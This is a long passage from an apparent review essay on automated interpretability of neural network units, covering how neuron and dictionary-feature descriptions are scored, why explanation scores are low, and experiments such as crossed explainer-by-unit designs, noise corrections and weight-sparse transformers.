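Here h is the residual-stream vector at the earlier layer, and h_final is the vector at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. W_U is the model's matrix for turning a final vector into scores for every token in its vocabulary, and norm is the rescaling applied before it. To read a neuron, one substitutes w or −w for h. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that the neuron makes the model more likely to write.

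The averaging removes effects that depend on one prompt. Suppose a vector raises the score of "John" by 2 on each of two prompts, but raises "bank" by 3 on the first and lowers it by 3 on the second. The averages are 2 for "John" and 0 for "bank", so only "John" appears in the list. An older method, the logit lens, skips J and applies W_U directly, which works only if a direction has the same meaning in an early layer as in the last one.

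The J-lens has limits as a tool for counting concepts. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the model. Some positions also contribute very noisy gradients to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. The new lens finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens does.

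### One concept at a time

Shone and Dunlap examined outputs in this way to get their figure of about 1 percent or fewer for cases in which a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once. They also tested what neurons do by switching them off and moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

A neuron can be polysemantic by this measure but not by one based on triggers, or the reverse. The "John" neuron has unrelated triggers but adds one concept. A neuron that fires only on names of weekdays would count as monosemantic by its triggers, even if its vector promoted both "meeting" and "volcano".

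The 1 percent is also a share of cases, whereas earlier studies estimated the share of neurons that mix concepts. A neuron can mix concepts without contributing two at once, by contributing one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. This can happen if its activation can be positive or negative, or if later layers respond to different parts of the same vector in different contexts.

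The low figure is still evidence that a typical neuron is not an arbitrary mixture. If a model stored many unrelated concepts by spreading each one over the same neurons, we would expect the neurons' vectors to combine those concepts and the word lists to often look mixed. The evidence is weaker for concepts that take several tokens to name, because the J-lens could miss such a concept and make a neuron look cleaner than it is.

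The study also found that it usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so facts were spread out. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still interpret them. Discussions of superposition often confuse being spread across many neurons with being uninterpretable.

This is consistent with the low explanation scores of 2023. A neuron might promote one word in 44 unrelated kinds of context, firing equally often and equally strongly in each. A description of any one context would then score about 0.15, the average for GPT-2 XL, even though the neuron does only one thing. The phrase "just before the word John" would cover every context, but it is harder for a scorer to use than "names of weekdays", because the scorer has to predict what the subject model will write next. If it identifies half the places where the neuron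 fires and makes no false predictions, the score is √0.5, or about 0.71. The highest achievable score would then depend partly on the scorer's knowledge.

### Scoring a description by its effects

Paulo and colleagues found the same problem among dictionary features. One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation. A description of what triggers it had a detection score of only 0.6, while random descriptions score about 0.5. The feature fires where words about reputation are likely to come next, but those places have little else in common.

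They call such a unit an output feature and propose intervention scoring to test descriptions of its effects. The subject model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature's activity changed. A scorer reads both continuations, and the score is

S = average of [log p(z | changed text) − log p(z | normal text)]

where z is the description and p is the probability that the scorer assigns to it after reading the text. If "words about reputation" has a probability of 0.002 after the normal text and 0.02 after the changed text, that prompt contributes ln 10, or about 2.3. A description that has nothing to do with the change should average about zero.

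A strong enough push makes any feature look interpretable, because the model then writes much the same words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, measured by how far the push shifts the model's next-token probabilities (the average Kullback–Leibler divergence).

On average, features with lower fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores. Many features that would have counted as unexplained had effects that a description could capture. These results come from one fairly late layer, close to the output, so features like these may be less common earlier in the model. The correlation was also slight, so many features may still score badly on both tests.

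Intervention scores distinguished a trained sparse autoencoder from a randomly initialised one, and real descriptions from shuffled ones. This is somewhat reassuring, because fuzzing scores can be high even for features of random networks. The two kinds of score also measure different things. Huang and colleagues had already found that neurons chosen by their descriptions' scores often affected the model's answers little more than random neurons did.

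Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, wrote descriptions from a unit's effects instead of its triggers. One of their methods amplifies a feature and lists the tokens that become more likely. Another applies the model's vocabulary matrix to the feature's vector, as the logit lens does. These descriptions predicted a feature's effect on the output better than descriptions written from activating text did, and combining both kinds of evidence worked best on tests of both triggers and effects.

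If evidence about a unit's outputs improves even the prediction of what makes it fire, then some trigger-based descriptions scored low because their explainers hadn't seen that evidence. EleutherAI saw no such benefit when it gave its explainer the words that a feature makes more likely, so the result may depend on how the explainer combines the two kinds of evidence. Tigges and colleagues' modes combine both from the start by grouping a neuron's activity according to what drives it and how later neurons use it.

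### More than one concept

The other way to change the form is to let a description name several concepts. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that forcing one description on a polysemantic neuron produces vague generalisations. One likely example comes from Paulo and colleagues, whose explainer described a feature as nouns for sports, social groups and objects, often related to identity, community or competition. That description had a detection score of 0.70, compared with 0.95 for a feature described as feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence.

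PRISM, a method from Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), instead sorts the passages that activate a unit into groups of similar passages and has a language model describe each group separately. It also scores how similar the descriptions are, since they should mean nearly the same thing for a clean unit and differ for a mixed one. In its developers' tests, PRISM's descriptions were more accurate than those from methods that write only one per unit.

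A list of concepts still treats every trigger as equally strong. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, give each concept a weight, so that a description becomes a formula such as

predicted activation = w₁ × P(dog) + w₂ × P(pet)

where P(dog) is the probability that an image contains a dog.

They turned to this form because strong activations accounted for little of what neurons did in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. They switched off each neuron and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for 0.26 percent of its total effect, and the top 100 for 1.5 percent. The top tenth of images accounted for only 31 percent.

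This seems to conflict with Tigges and colleagues' finding that neurons in a language model have most of their influence when they are strongly active. But the two studies used different networks and measures. Oikarinen and Weng added up the sizes of a neuron's effects, whether helpful or harmful, so thousands of tiny changes count in full even if they nearly cancel out. Tigges and colleagues removed weak activations together and measured the net loss, in which such changes cancel. So a description may ignore most of a neuron's small effects and still cover nearly everything that matters to the model's overall performance.

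To write a linear description, Oikarinen and Weng first estimate how strongly each concept is present in each image, using either human labels or the image-and-text model SigLIP. They then give every concept a provisional weight with a regression that favours using few concepts. A search tries ten of the most promising concepts, adds the one that most improves the prediction to the description, and repeats. It stops when the description has ten concepts, or sooner if another would improve the prediction too little.

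One neuron in the network's last block responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A phrase based on its strongest images would cover only snow and skiing. Another neuron is nearly monosemantic because it responds to different kinds of bird at different strengths, but a single phrase would still leave out which birds activate it more strongly.

The invented neuron that scored 0.58 despite having one main meaning shows how much each part of the new form can add. Call its full-strength trigger A and its half-strength one, which is eight times as common, B. The two never coincide. On ordinary text, the correlations are roughly as follows:

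| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| A | 0.58 |
| B | 0.82 |
| A or B | 0.96 |
| A, and B at half strength | 1.00 |

Most of the gain comes from naming the second concept, and the weights add little. The best single phrase describes the weaker trigger, because it covers more of the neuron's total activity. A test built from top-activating excerpts would favour A instead. So if only one phrase is allowed, which one counts as correct depends on the test text.

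When Oikarinen and Weng replaced neurons' activations with simulated ones, linear descriptions scored more than three times as high as descriptions from earlier methods. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the linear form, because the earlier methods produced a single phrase and most targeted only the strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng used a different version of SigLIP for the simulator to keep it from sharing the explainer's mistakes, but two models from the same family may still share some.

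### Charging for length

A long enough description can fit any unit. At the extreme, it could list the weights of the unit and of every earlier layer, with instructions for calculating the activation. A scorer able to follow those instructions would predict every activation exactly, but nobody would understand the unit any better.

Testing on fresh text doesn't distinguish an orderly unit from one whose triggers have simply been listed thoroughly. It catches descriptions that fit only the excerpts the explainer saw, but a long list of a unit's true triggers will also score well on new text. To separate the two cases, the score has to penalise longer descriptions.

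Suppose that a unit has k unrelated triggers, all rare, equally common and equally strong. A description that names m of them accounts for about m/k of the variance in the unit's activations, so its correlation is √(m/k). If each named trigger costs 0.1, the score after the charge is

net score = m/k − 0.1 × m

Another trigger is worth naming only if it accounts for more than 0.1 of the variance, so k must be less than 10. The table compares four units.

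| Triggers the unit has | Correlation, one named | Correlation, all named | Best net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0 |

Without a penalty for each phrase in the explanation, an explainer that names every trigger gets a perfect score on all four units. With a penalty of 0.1 per phrase, the unit with 20 triggers scores zero, because each phrase adds less to the score than the penalty subtracts. A neuron with one main trigger and several weak ones scores higher than its number of triggers suggests. If the main trigger accounts for 80 percent of the variance and ten weak ones share the rest, naming only the main trigger gives a net score of 0.7, while naming all eleven gives −0.1.

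Oikarinen and Weng's search penalizes longer explanations by dropping any concept that improves the prediction too little. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't factor length into their scores, although they consider shorter descriptions more useful.

Choosing the size of the penalty is harder than adding one. At 0.02 per trigger instead of 0.1, the unit with 20 triggers would have a net score of 0.6 and would look fairly interpretable. So people disagree about whether units are readable partly because they disagree about how long an explanation can be. Someone who accepts a paragraph per neuron will find many more readable neurons than someone who insists on a phrase, even if they agree on every trigger.

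Counting words or concepts can also mislead, because a broad phrase may actually be a list. "Nouns for sports, social groups and objects" could count as one concept or three. It is more useful to test whether a phrase predicts triggers beyond those it was based on. If the unit with 20 triggers always fires just before "John", then "just before the word John" names one thing, and its net score could be as high as 0.9. The phrase would also predict the unit's activity in a twenty-first context, which a list of the first 20 would miss.

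## Which experiments can separate the readings

An explanation score depends on the unit, the explainer, the scorer and the form of the description. Most published comparisons change only one of these. Such a comparison can show that the unit or the explainer matters, but researchers have to vary both in the same experiment to find out which matters more.

### Several explainers on several kinds of unit

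In a crossed design, every explainer describes every kind of unit, while the scorer, the test excerpts and the permitted length of a description stay the same. The smallest version has two explainers and two kinds of unit. Here is an invented example with average scores:

| | Neurons | Dictionary features | Lead of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak explainer | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Strong explainer | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
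| Gain from the strong explainer | 0.25 | 0.10 | |

The explainer effect is the average gain from the strong explainer, and the unit effect is the average lead of features. The interaction is the difference between the two gains:

explainer effect = (0.25 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.175

unit effect = (0.30 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.225

interaction = 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15

On average, the unit matters slightly more than the explainer, but the share of a rise in score that each seems to explain depends on which is changed first. Suppose a research group starts with the weak explainer and neurons, at 0.15, and wants to know why its scores are so far below 0.55. If it improves the explainer first, it gains 0.25, and switching to features then adds 0.15, so the explainer seems to account for 62.5 percent of the rise. If it switches to features first, it gains 0.30, and the better explainer then adds only 0.10, or 25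 percent of the rise.

Both calculations are correct. Of the total rise of 0.40, 0.10 requires changing the explainer and 0.15 requires changing the units. Either change can produce the remaining 0.15, so that part is attributed to the change made first. Two groups could therefore agree on all four scores and still disagree about the main cause, if one measured the advantage of features with the weak explainer (0.30) and the other measured it with the strong one (0.15).

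The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. If the four scores belonged to single units, squaring them would give the variance accounted for, which would be 0.02 and 0.20 with the weak explainer and 0.16 and 0.30 with the strong one. The features' lead would then fall from 0.18 to 0.14, a drop of about a fifth instead of a half.

Lee and colleagues nearly ran a crossed design in 2023, on neurons only. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe two groups of GPT-2 XL neurons, one random and one with published scores above 0.35. They tested OpenAI's original prompt and four simpler ones, and kept the same simulator throughout. One of the simpler prompts, "summary", shows an ordinary excerpt followed by a list of its most active tokens.

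| Explainer and prompt | Random neurons | Higher-scoring neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original | 0.096 | 0.242 |
| GPT-3.5, summary | 0.125 | 0.293 |
| GPT-4, original | 0.121 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4, summary | 0.124 | 0.225 |

On random neurons, GPT-4's lead of 0.025 disappeared once GPT-3.5 had the simpler prompt. The choice of neurons changed scores by 0.10 to 0.17. GPT-3.5 described 20 neurons per layer and GPT-4 described ten, so GPT-3.5's higher scores on the second group don't show that it was the better explainer.

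Five of the researchers also rated descriptions of higher-scoring neurons from 1 to 5. With the original prompt, GPT-3.5's descriptions averaged 3.49 and GPT-4's averaged 4.37, although GPT-3.5 had scored slightly higher with the simulator. The researchers rated the two models' descriptions separately, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a scorer can miss a difference between explainers that people notice. A crossed design therefore needs a second scorer to check that the pattern doesn't depend on the first.

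### Units with a known description

The features' lead was smaller under the strong explainer, perhaps because the weak explainer had missed roles that the neurons had, or perhaps because the features were close to the highest score the scorer could give. Units with a known correct description help to distinguish these causes. A researcher builds such a unit to respond to a chosen concept, so a low score can't mean that no good description exists.

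Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, built 54 artificial units of this kind. Each had a key phrase, such as "related to math", and gave a higher value the closer a text was to that phrase in the space of an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors. Their method, SASC, first finds the three-word sequences that activate a unit most. GPT-3 reads 30 of the top 50 and proposes five descriptions. It then writes sentences that fit each description and sentences that don't, and SASC keeps the description with the highest

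score = average activation on fitting text − average activation on other text

The researchers judged by hand whether the winning description was equivalent to the key phrase. They also tested the method with less relevant text to search, and with heavy noise in the activations that GPT-3's examples came from. The table gives the percentage of correct descriptions, with and without the scoring step.

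| Evidence | With scoring | Without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant text | 88 | 75 |
| Text from a random topic | 67 | 54 |
| Noisy activations | 68 | 46 |

The explainer and the units were the same in every row, so poor evidence alone caused a drop of about 20 percentage points. Choosing among candidate descriptions recovered part of that drop. Higher-scoring descriptions were also more often correct, which supports using scores to rank descriptions of clean units. Some of the failed descriptions were vague. For example, GPT-3 described a unit for ungrammatical text as responding to "language".

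*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions with known definitions, including numerical formulas, operations on strings and word detectors. For a word detector, the language model Vicuna-13B judges how well a word fits a concept, such as road transport. Explainers could choose their own inputs, read ten supplied examples (two of which fitted the concept), or both.

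For the road-transport detector, GPT-4 first tried "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and only "car" had a high value. It then tried "bus", "train", "boat" and "helicopter" and concluded that the function responds to ground vehicles. That description is slightly too broad, because "train" had a value of only 0.13.

To test a description, a separate evaluator model used it to pick the matching input from three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The success rates for word detectors were:

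| Explainer | Own inputs | Ready-made examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

This experiment pairs every explainer with every kind of evidence, rather than with every kind of unit. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 0.17 when the models chose their own inputs and by 0.01 when they also had examples. Schwettmann and colleagues found that the models searched too narrowly, starting with common words that don't reveal a function for, say, arachnids. For functions that map one thing to another, such as a gemstone to its colour, GPT-4 still led by 0.24 with both kinds of evidence. Better evidence can therefore make up for a weaker explainer on some tasks but not on others.

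Sixty of the word detectors are polysemantic by design, each responding to either of two concepts, such as winter sports or plants. GPT-4 usually described more complex functions like these less well. Researchers could build similar units with three, ten or 20 triggers and measure how far each explainer falls below the known maximum score.

For its 2023 study, OpenAI had made a smaller test of this sort, with 19 "neuron puzzles", which are handmade patterns of activation that each have a correct explanation. Lee and colleagues reused them and measured how similar a model's description was to the correct one. With the original prompt, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.842 and GPT-4 0.856. The scale leaves little room for differences. GPT-3.5's descriptions of random neurons, which mostly have poor descriptions, still had a similarity of 0.817 to OpenAI's published ones.

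These tests cannot show how many real neurons have a short description, because their designers gave the units simple roles. The success rates are also out of date, because the explainers are from 2023. The designed units are still useful as controls in experiments on real neurons.

### What a score of 0.3 means

Researchers can also use artificial units to calibrate the scorer, by giving it the correct description and measuring how well it predicts the activations. Suppose the average score is 0.6, and an explainer's own description of the same units scores 0.3. The scorer then accounts for 0.4 of the explainer's 0.7 shortfall from a perfect score, and the explainer accounts for 0.3. Without the calibration, the whole shortfall would appear to come from the explainer.

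If the scorer's mistakes are unrelated to those of the description, the two correlations multiply:

observed score = quality of the description × accuracy of the scorer

0.3 = 0.5 × 0.6

The description accounts for 25 percent of the variance in activations, so a perfect reader of it would score 0.5. The observed score corresponds to only 9 percent.

For a real neuron, the same correction would remove the scorer's contribution to the low score but leave open whether the explainer or the neuron caused the rest. If a scorer reaches 0.6 with perfect descriptions, the 2023 average of 0.15 would correspond to a description quality of 0.25, which is still low. Scoring alone could explain that average only if GPT-4 reached about 0.15 with perfect descriptions.

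The 0.6 figure applies to real neurons only if the artificial units are about as hard to simulate and fire about as rarely.

Schwettmann and colleagues ran a version of this check on their evaluator. They gave several models the true descriptions and chose a fine-tuned Vicuna-13B because it matched the descriptions to inputs more accurately than GPT-4 did.

### Tests that need no description

Another approach removes the explainer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested whether a judge can recognise what a dictionary feature responds to without putting it into words. The judge sees five short passages, four that activate the feature at similar strengths and an intruder that activates only other features. The judge has to find the intruder, and random guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time.

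The researchers did this themselves for 56 features of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They were right 65 percent of the time, and 78 percent of the time on the strongest activations. They scored over 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven.

A feature with several triggers can still score well above chance. Suppose a feature has k equally common, unrelated triggers and the judge recognises each of them. The judge can rule out any passage that shares its topic with another, and has to guess among the rest. With two triggers, half of the time the four activating passages split three to one, which leaves the unmatched passage and the intruder as candidates. Otherwise only the intruder remains. The expected accuracy is therefore ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75. The same reasoning gives 0.56 for three triggers and 0.29 for ten.

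The 65 percent average could therefore come from features with two or three triggers each, from a combination of very clean and very mixed features, or from judges who missed some patterns. The wide spread of scores makes a combination more likely than features that are all mixed to a similar degree.

Experiments that remove the explainer still need a capable observer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a 0.84 correlation with human accuracy across features, but Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27 percent of the time, and its correlation was 0.64. A group that used only Llama 3.1 8B would have concluded that nearly all the features were unreadable. Paulo and Belrose also tried a small embedding model, which checks whether activating passages resemble one another. It took little compute, but its results were close to chance except on the strongest activations.

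Human accuracy at finding intruders correlated with fuzzing scores at 0.69 and with detection scores at 0.50. Features that people recognise easily therefore tend to get better explanation scores, which is evidence that the scores partly reflect the units. Poor descriptions or faulty scoring could explain why the correlations are far from 1.

For vision models, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the human judge with a measure of image similarity. They automated the choice between two new images from Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 study. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity of a new image q to a set of example images E. The automated judge calculates

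d(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

p = σ(α × [d(q⁺) − d(q⁻)])

E⁺ and E⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating examples, and q⁺ and q⁻ are the two new images. The logistic function σ turns the result into p, the probability of choosing correctly, and α sets how confident the judge is. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 tasks.

These scores correlated at 0.80 with the human results for individual units. The researchers then used the scores to predict which untested units in two networks would be easiest and hardest, and 236 new participants found those units easy and hard as predicted.

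The automated judge scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. In the models with the widest spread, a separate cluster of units scored only slightly above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. No explainer was involved, so poor descriptions can't account for this cluster. More accurate image classifiers tended to have less readable units (a correlation of −0.54). The earlier study of nine models was too small to establish this relation.

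One network's units also became harder to interpret later in training. Their average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data, then declined while the network's accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that more complex detectors replaced simple ones for colours and shapes. If so, a unit can become harder to interpret without mixing unrelated concepts.

A similarity measure may miss an abstract pattern, such as the V shape that Cammarata found in cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Like the human test, it can also give a high score to a mixed unit. That may be one reason a first test on sparse autoencoders showed no systematic advantage over the networks' original units.

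### Reference points for a score

An explanation score is easier to interpret next to scores from deliberately poor or unusually good alternatives. The simplest poor alternative is another unit's description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, shuffling the descriptions brought scores close to zero. The paper recommends also reporting the best score a rule can reach without any description. On the same passages, the best rule based on a token's position scored only 0.015.

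Token-lookup tables are a stricter comparison. Each table lists a unit's average activation for each token and predicts that value wherever the token occurs. In 2023, Bills and colleagues found some of their more interesting neurons, including ones for similes, by looking for neurons that these tables predicted badly.

Suppose a unit fires on half of the occurrences of "stop", depending on the words before it. On ordinary text, the predictions of a lookup table that uses only the current token have a correlation of about √0.5, or 0.71, with the unit's activations. The description "the word 'stop'" also scores 0.71, so it is no better than the table. A description that names the right context could score 1. Lookup tables would be especially useful as a baseline for features of random networks, which mostly respond to particular tokens and often get high scores.

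Comparing a kind of unit with random directions tests whether it deserves special attention. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, dictionary features were easier to explain than random directions, but individual coordinates of the residual stream were not. Random directions can still carry information from the text, so Heap and colleagues also recommend using a copy of the subject model with random weights as a control.

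Human experts' scores are a reference point for explainer models, but not an upper limit. If an expert's description of a unit scores 0.55, the best possible description scores at least 0.55. It may score higher, since Transluce's explainer outscored its expert on most neurons.

### Correcting for noise

Repeated measurements reveal how much of a disagreement is due to chance. One common method splits the test excerpts into two halves, scores every unit on each half, and correlates the two sets of scores. As *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) explains for brain recordings, an average over half of the data contains twice as much noise variance. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

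reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

Here r is the correlation between the halves. Noise in two measures weakens the correlation between them, and the standard correction, given in *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), is

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first × reliability of second)

Suppose that explanation scores correlate at only 0.30 with people's judgements of readability. If the two halves of the explanation test correlate at 0.10, the reliability of the scores is 0.18. If the human judgements have a reliability of 0.87, the corrected correlation is 0.30 / √(0.18 × 0.87), or about 0.76. The underlying agreement would then be strong, and the observed correlation would be low because the measurements are noisy.

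The human results used to check the automated vision measure were noisy because only about 30 people judged each unit. The researchers estimated that even a perfect measure would correlate with them at only 0.82, so the observed correlation of 0.80 is close to the maximum.

The same reasoning shows how many draws of excerpts are needed for stable scores. In the experiments of van der Ben and colleagues, detection scores on Pythia had a reliability of about 0.18 between draws. Averaging over about 19 draws would raise it to 0.8, if errors in different draws are independent. Simulation scores had a reliability of around zero, so this calculation gives no number of draws that would be enough.

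This correction can't fix a low average score. Brain recordings vary when a person hears the same story twice, so even a perfect model can't predict them exactly. A neuron in a language model gives the same activation each time it processes the same text, so there is no such noise to remove. Only the scorer's random mistakes lower the average in this way, and researchers can reduce them by averaging several of its predictions for each token.

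A corrected figure can also be too high. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) notes that noise sometimes pushes corrected correlations above 1. Systematic errors are another problem. If a scorer always misreads the same phrase, the error recurs in both halves of a test and counts as reliability.

### Why failed explainers can't prove a unit uninterpretable

A researcher can prove that a unit has a good description by finding one, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every possible description. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten words. In principle, an exhaustive search could settle the question for one scorer and one length limit, but there are too many sequences to score, and any real set of explainers tries only a tiny fraction of them.

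Human inspection has the same limit. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three experts whether bad descriptions were due to the explainer or the feature. Three language models had described all 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and one scorer had tested the descriptions. The experts inspected some of the features and labelled a description inadequate if it missed a pattern in the activating passages. If they found no coherent pattern, they labelled the feature noisy.

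The three experts labelled some features by hand and found 16, 20 and 25 noisy features respectively, but only 5, 9 and 6 with a pattern the explainers had missed. A classifier then extended each expert's labels to the whole set, marking 43 to 46 percent of features as noisy and 5 to 9 percent as badly explained. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures came from the sparse autoencoder.

The percentages for the whole set are rough. Compared with a set of reference labels, the experts' labels had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's had only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference labels were also not independent, because one of the researchers had made them with help from Claude Opus 4.8.

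A more basic difficulty is that a feature counted as "noisy" if an expert saw no pattern in about 20 passages. One expert rejected the description "missing" for a feature because few passages seemed to fit it. On a second look, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the description. An output feature, such as the one for words about reputation, could also look noisy. The study is good evidence that people find many dictionary features hard to read, but it can't show that those features have no pattern.

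Failures by explainers still count as evidence, and artificial units help to measure how much. Suppose that a unit is equally likely to have a short description or not, and that an explainer misses a share m of the descriptions that exist. After one failure, the chance that the unit has a description is

m / (1 + m)

In SASC's test, GPT-3 missed 12 percent of the descriptions when it had relevant text. At that rate, a failure would lower the chance that a unit is interpretable from 50 to 11 percent. With text from a random topic, GPT-3 missed 33 percent, and a failure would lower the chance only to 25 percent. If a second explainer also missed 33 percent, but for unrelated reasons, two failures would lower it to 10 percent. If both explainers failed because they read the same unhelpful passages, the chance would stay at 25 percent. Real units are probably harder to explain than those in SASC's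 test, so all these chances may be too low.

If explainers all read the same excerpts and the stronger ones stop getting higher scores, we can conclude that more capability adds little under those conditions. This doesn't show that the remaining shortfall is due to the units.

A flat curve would be stronger evidence against the units if the explainers also had varied text, could run experiments and could write longer descriptions. To rule out the scorer as the cause of the flat curve, it would have to give clearly higher scores to correct descriptions of artificial units. If the explainers kept improving on hard artificial units while their scores on neurons stayed at 0.3, the most likely explanation would be that the neurons can't be described within the permitted length. Even then, a new kind of evidence could overturn the conclusion.

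### What nobody has yet measured

The table lists studies by the kind of explainer and the kind of unit they tested. A dash marks a combination that none of them covers.

| Explainer | Neurons | Dictionary features | Random directions | Artificial units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads excerpts | Lee and colleagues | Paulo and colleagues | *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* | Singh and colleagues |
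| Model trained to explain | Choi and colleagues | Li and colleagues | – | – |
| Agent that runs experiments | Tigges and colleagues | Han and colleagues | – | Schwettmann and colleagues |
| Person | Choi and colleagues | Paulo and colleagues | – | Bills and colleagues |

The columns for neurons and features are full, but their entries come from different subject models, scorers and texts, so a difference between two entries could reflect several causes. Bricken and colleagues had both a person and Claude examine neurons and features from the same layer, and features did better both times. However, the person graded hypotheses on a rubric while Claude predicted activations, so the sizes of the two leads can't be compared.

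Paulo and colleagues come closest to a complete two-by-two table of explainers and unit types. They had Llama 3.1 70B describe both neurons and features, and had several other explainers describe features. Having one of those other explainers describe the neurons too, with the same scorer and excerpts, would complete the table. The most informative explainer to add would be an agent, because agents and feedback have improved descriptions more than extra model capability has. Han and colleagues already compared an agent with a single pass by the same model, but only on features.

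Such an experiment can be small. In the Pythia experiments, single features' simulation scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3. If a unit's scores under two explainers were unrelated, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.42. With 200 neurons and 200 features, the standard error of the interaction would be 0.42 × √(2/200), or about 0.04. An interaction of 0.15, as in the invented example, would be more than three times that standard error. Errors shared by all neurons or all features would not average out, so the experiment would still need several draws of excerpts.

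## Where each reading would send research effort

Nobody has yet tested several explainers on several kinds of unit with the same scorer, so research groups have to choose what to work on before they know why scores are low. Those who blame weak explainers would train better ones, let explainers run experiments, or wait for more capable models. Those who blame the units would build better dictionaries or train networks whose units are easier to interpret. Those who blame the scoring would fix it first, since faulty scoring can't show whether other work has helped.

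### Better explainers

Cammarata wants researchers to study a network's own neurons and circuits, using AI agents to run many experiments. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire have used agents this way. At Transluce, Choi and colleagues instead trained a small explainer that can describe every neuron with little compute.

Interpretability researchers can wait for better general-purpose models at almost no cost, because AI companies pay for that progress anyway. However, explainers more capable than Llama 3.1 70B did little better than it when they read the same excerpts. Better models will probably help agents more than explainers that write a description in one pass, because an agent's model also chooses the experiments.

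Subject models keep growing, and OpenAI's 2023 explanation scores were lower for larger ones. Waiting for better explainers works only if they improve faster than new subject models become harder to describe.

### Cleaner units

EleutherAI replaced sparse autoencoders with transcoders to get units that are easier to describe. Others change the network itself, as Anthropic did with SoLU in 2022. OpenAI has since tried removing most of a network's connections.

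In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

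They tested the models on 20 simple choices between two ways of continuing a program, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it while every other part stayed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

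The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues found that the model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a mistake in the model's output is stronger evidence of understanding than a high explanation score, which shows only that a description predicts when a unit fires.

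The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. Keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is still difficult. To explain an existing dense model, the researchers trained a sparse model along with "bridges", small networks that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. The results are preliminary, and each dense model would need its own sparse model.

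*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the same idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model, Pythia-70m.

Goodfire's parameter decomposition leaves the trained network as it is and divides up its weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

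W ≈ Σ u_c · v_cᵀ

Each piece measures how far its input points along one direction, v_c, and outputs that amount along another, u_c. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can handle concepts in superposition.

Training looks for pieces of which only a few are needed for any given input. The model must still work when the other pieces are partly or wholly removed, in any combination. To enforce this, the method searches for the most damaging removals and trains against them.

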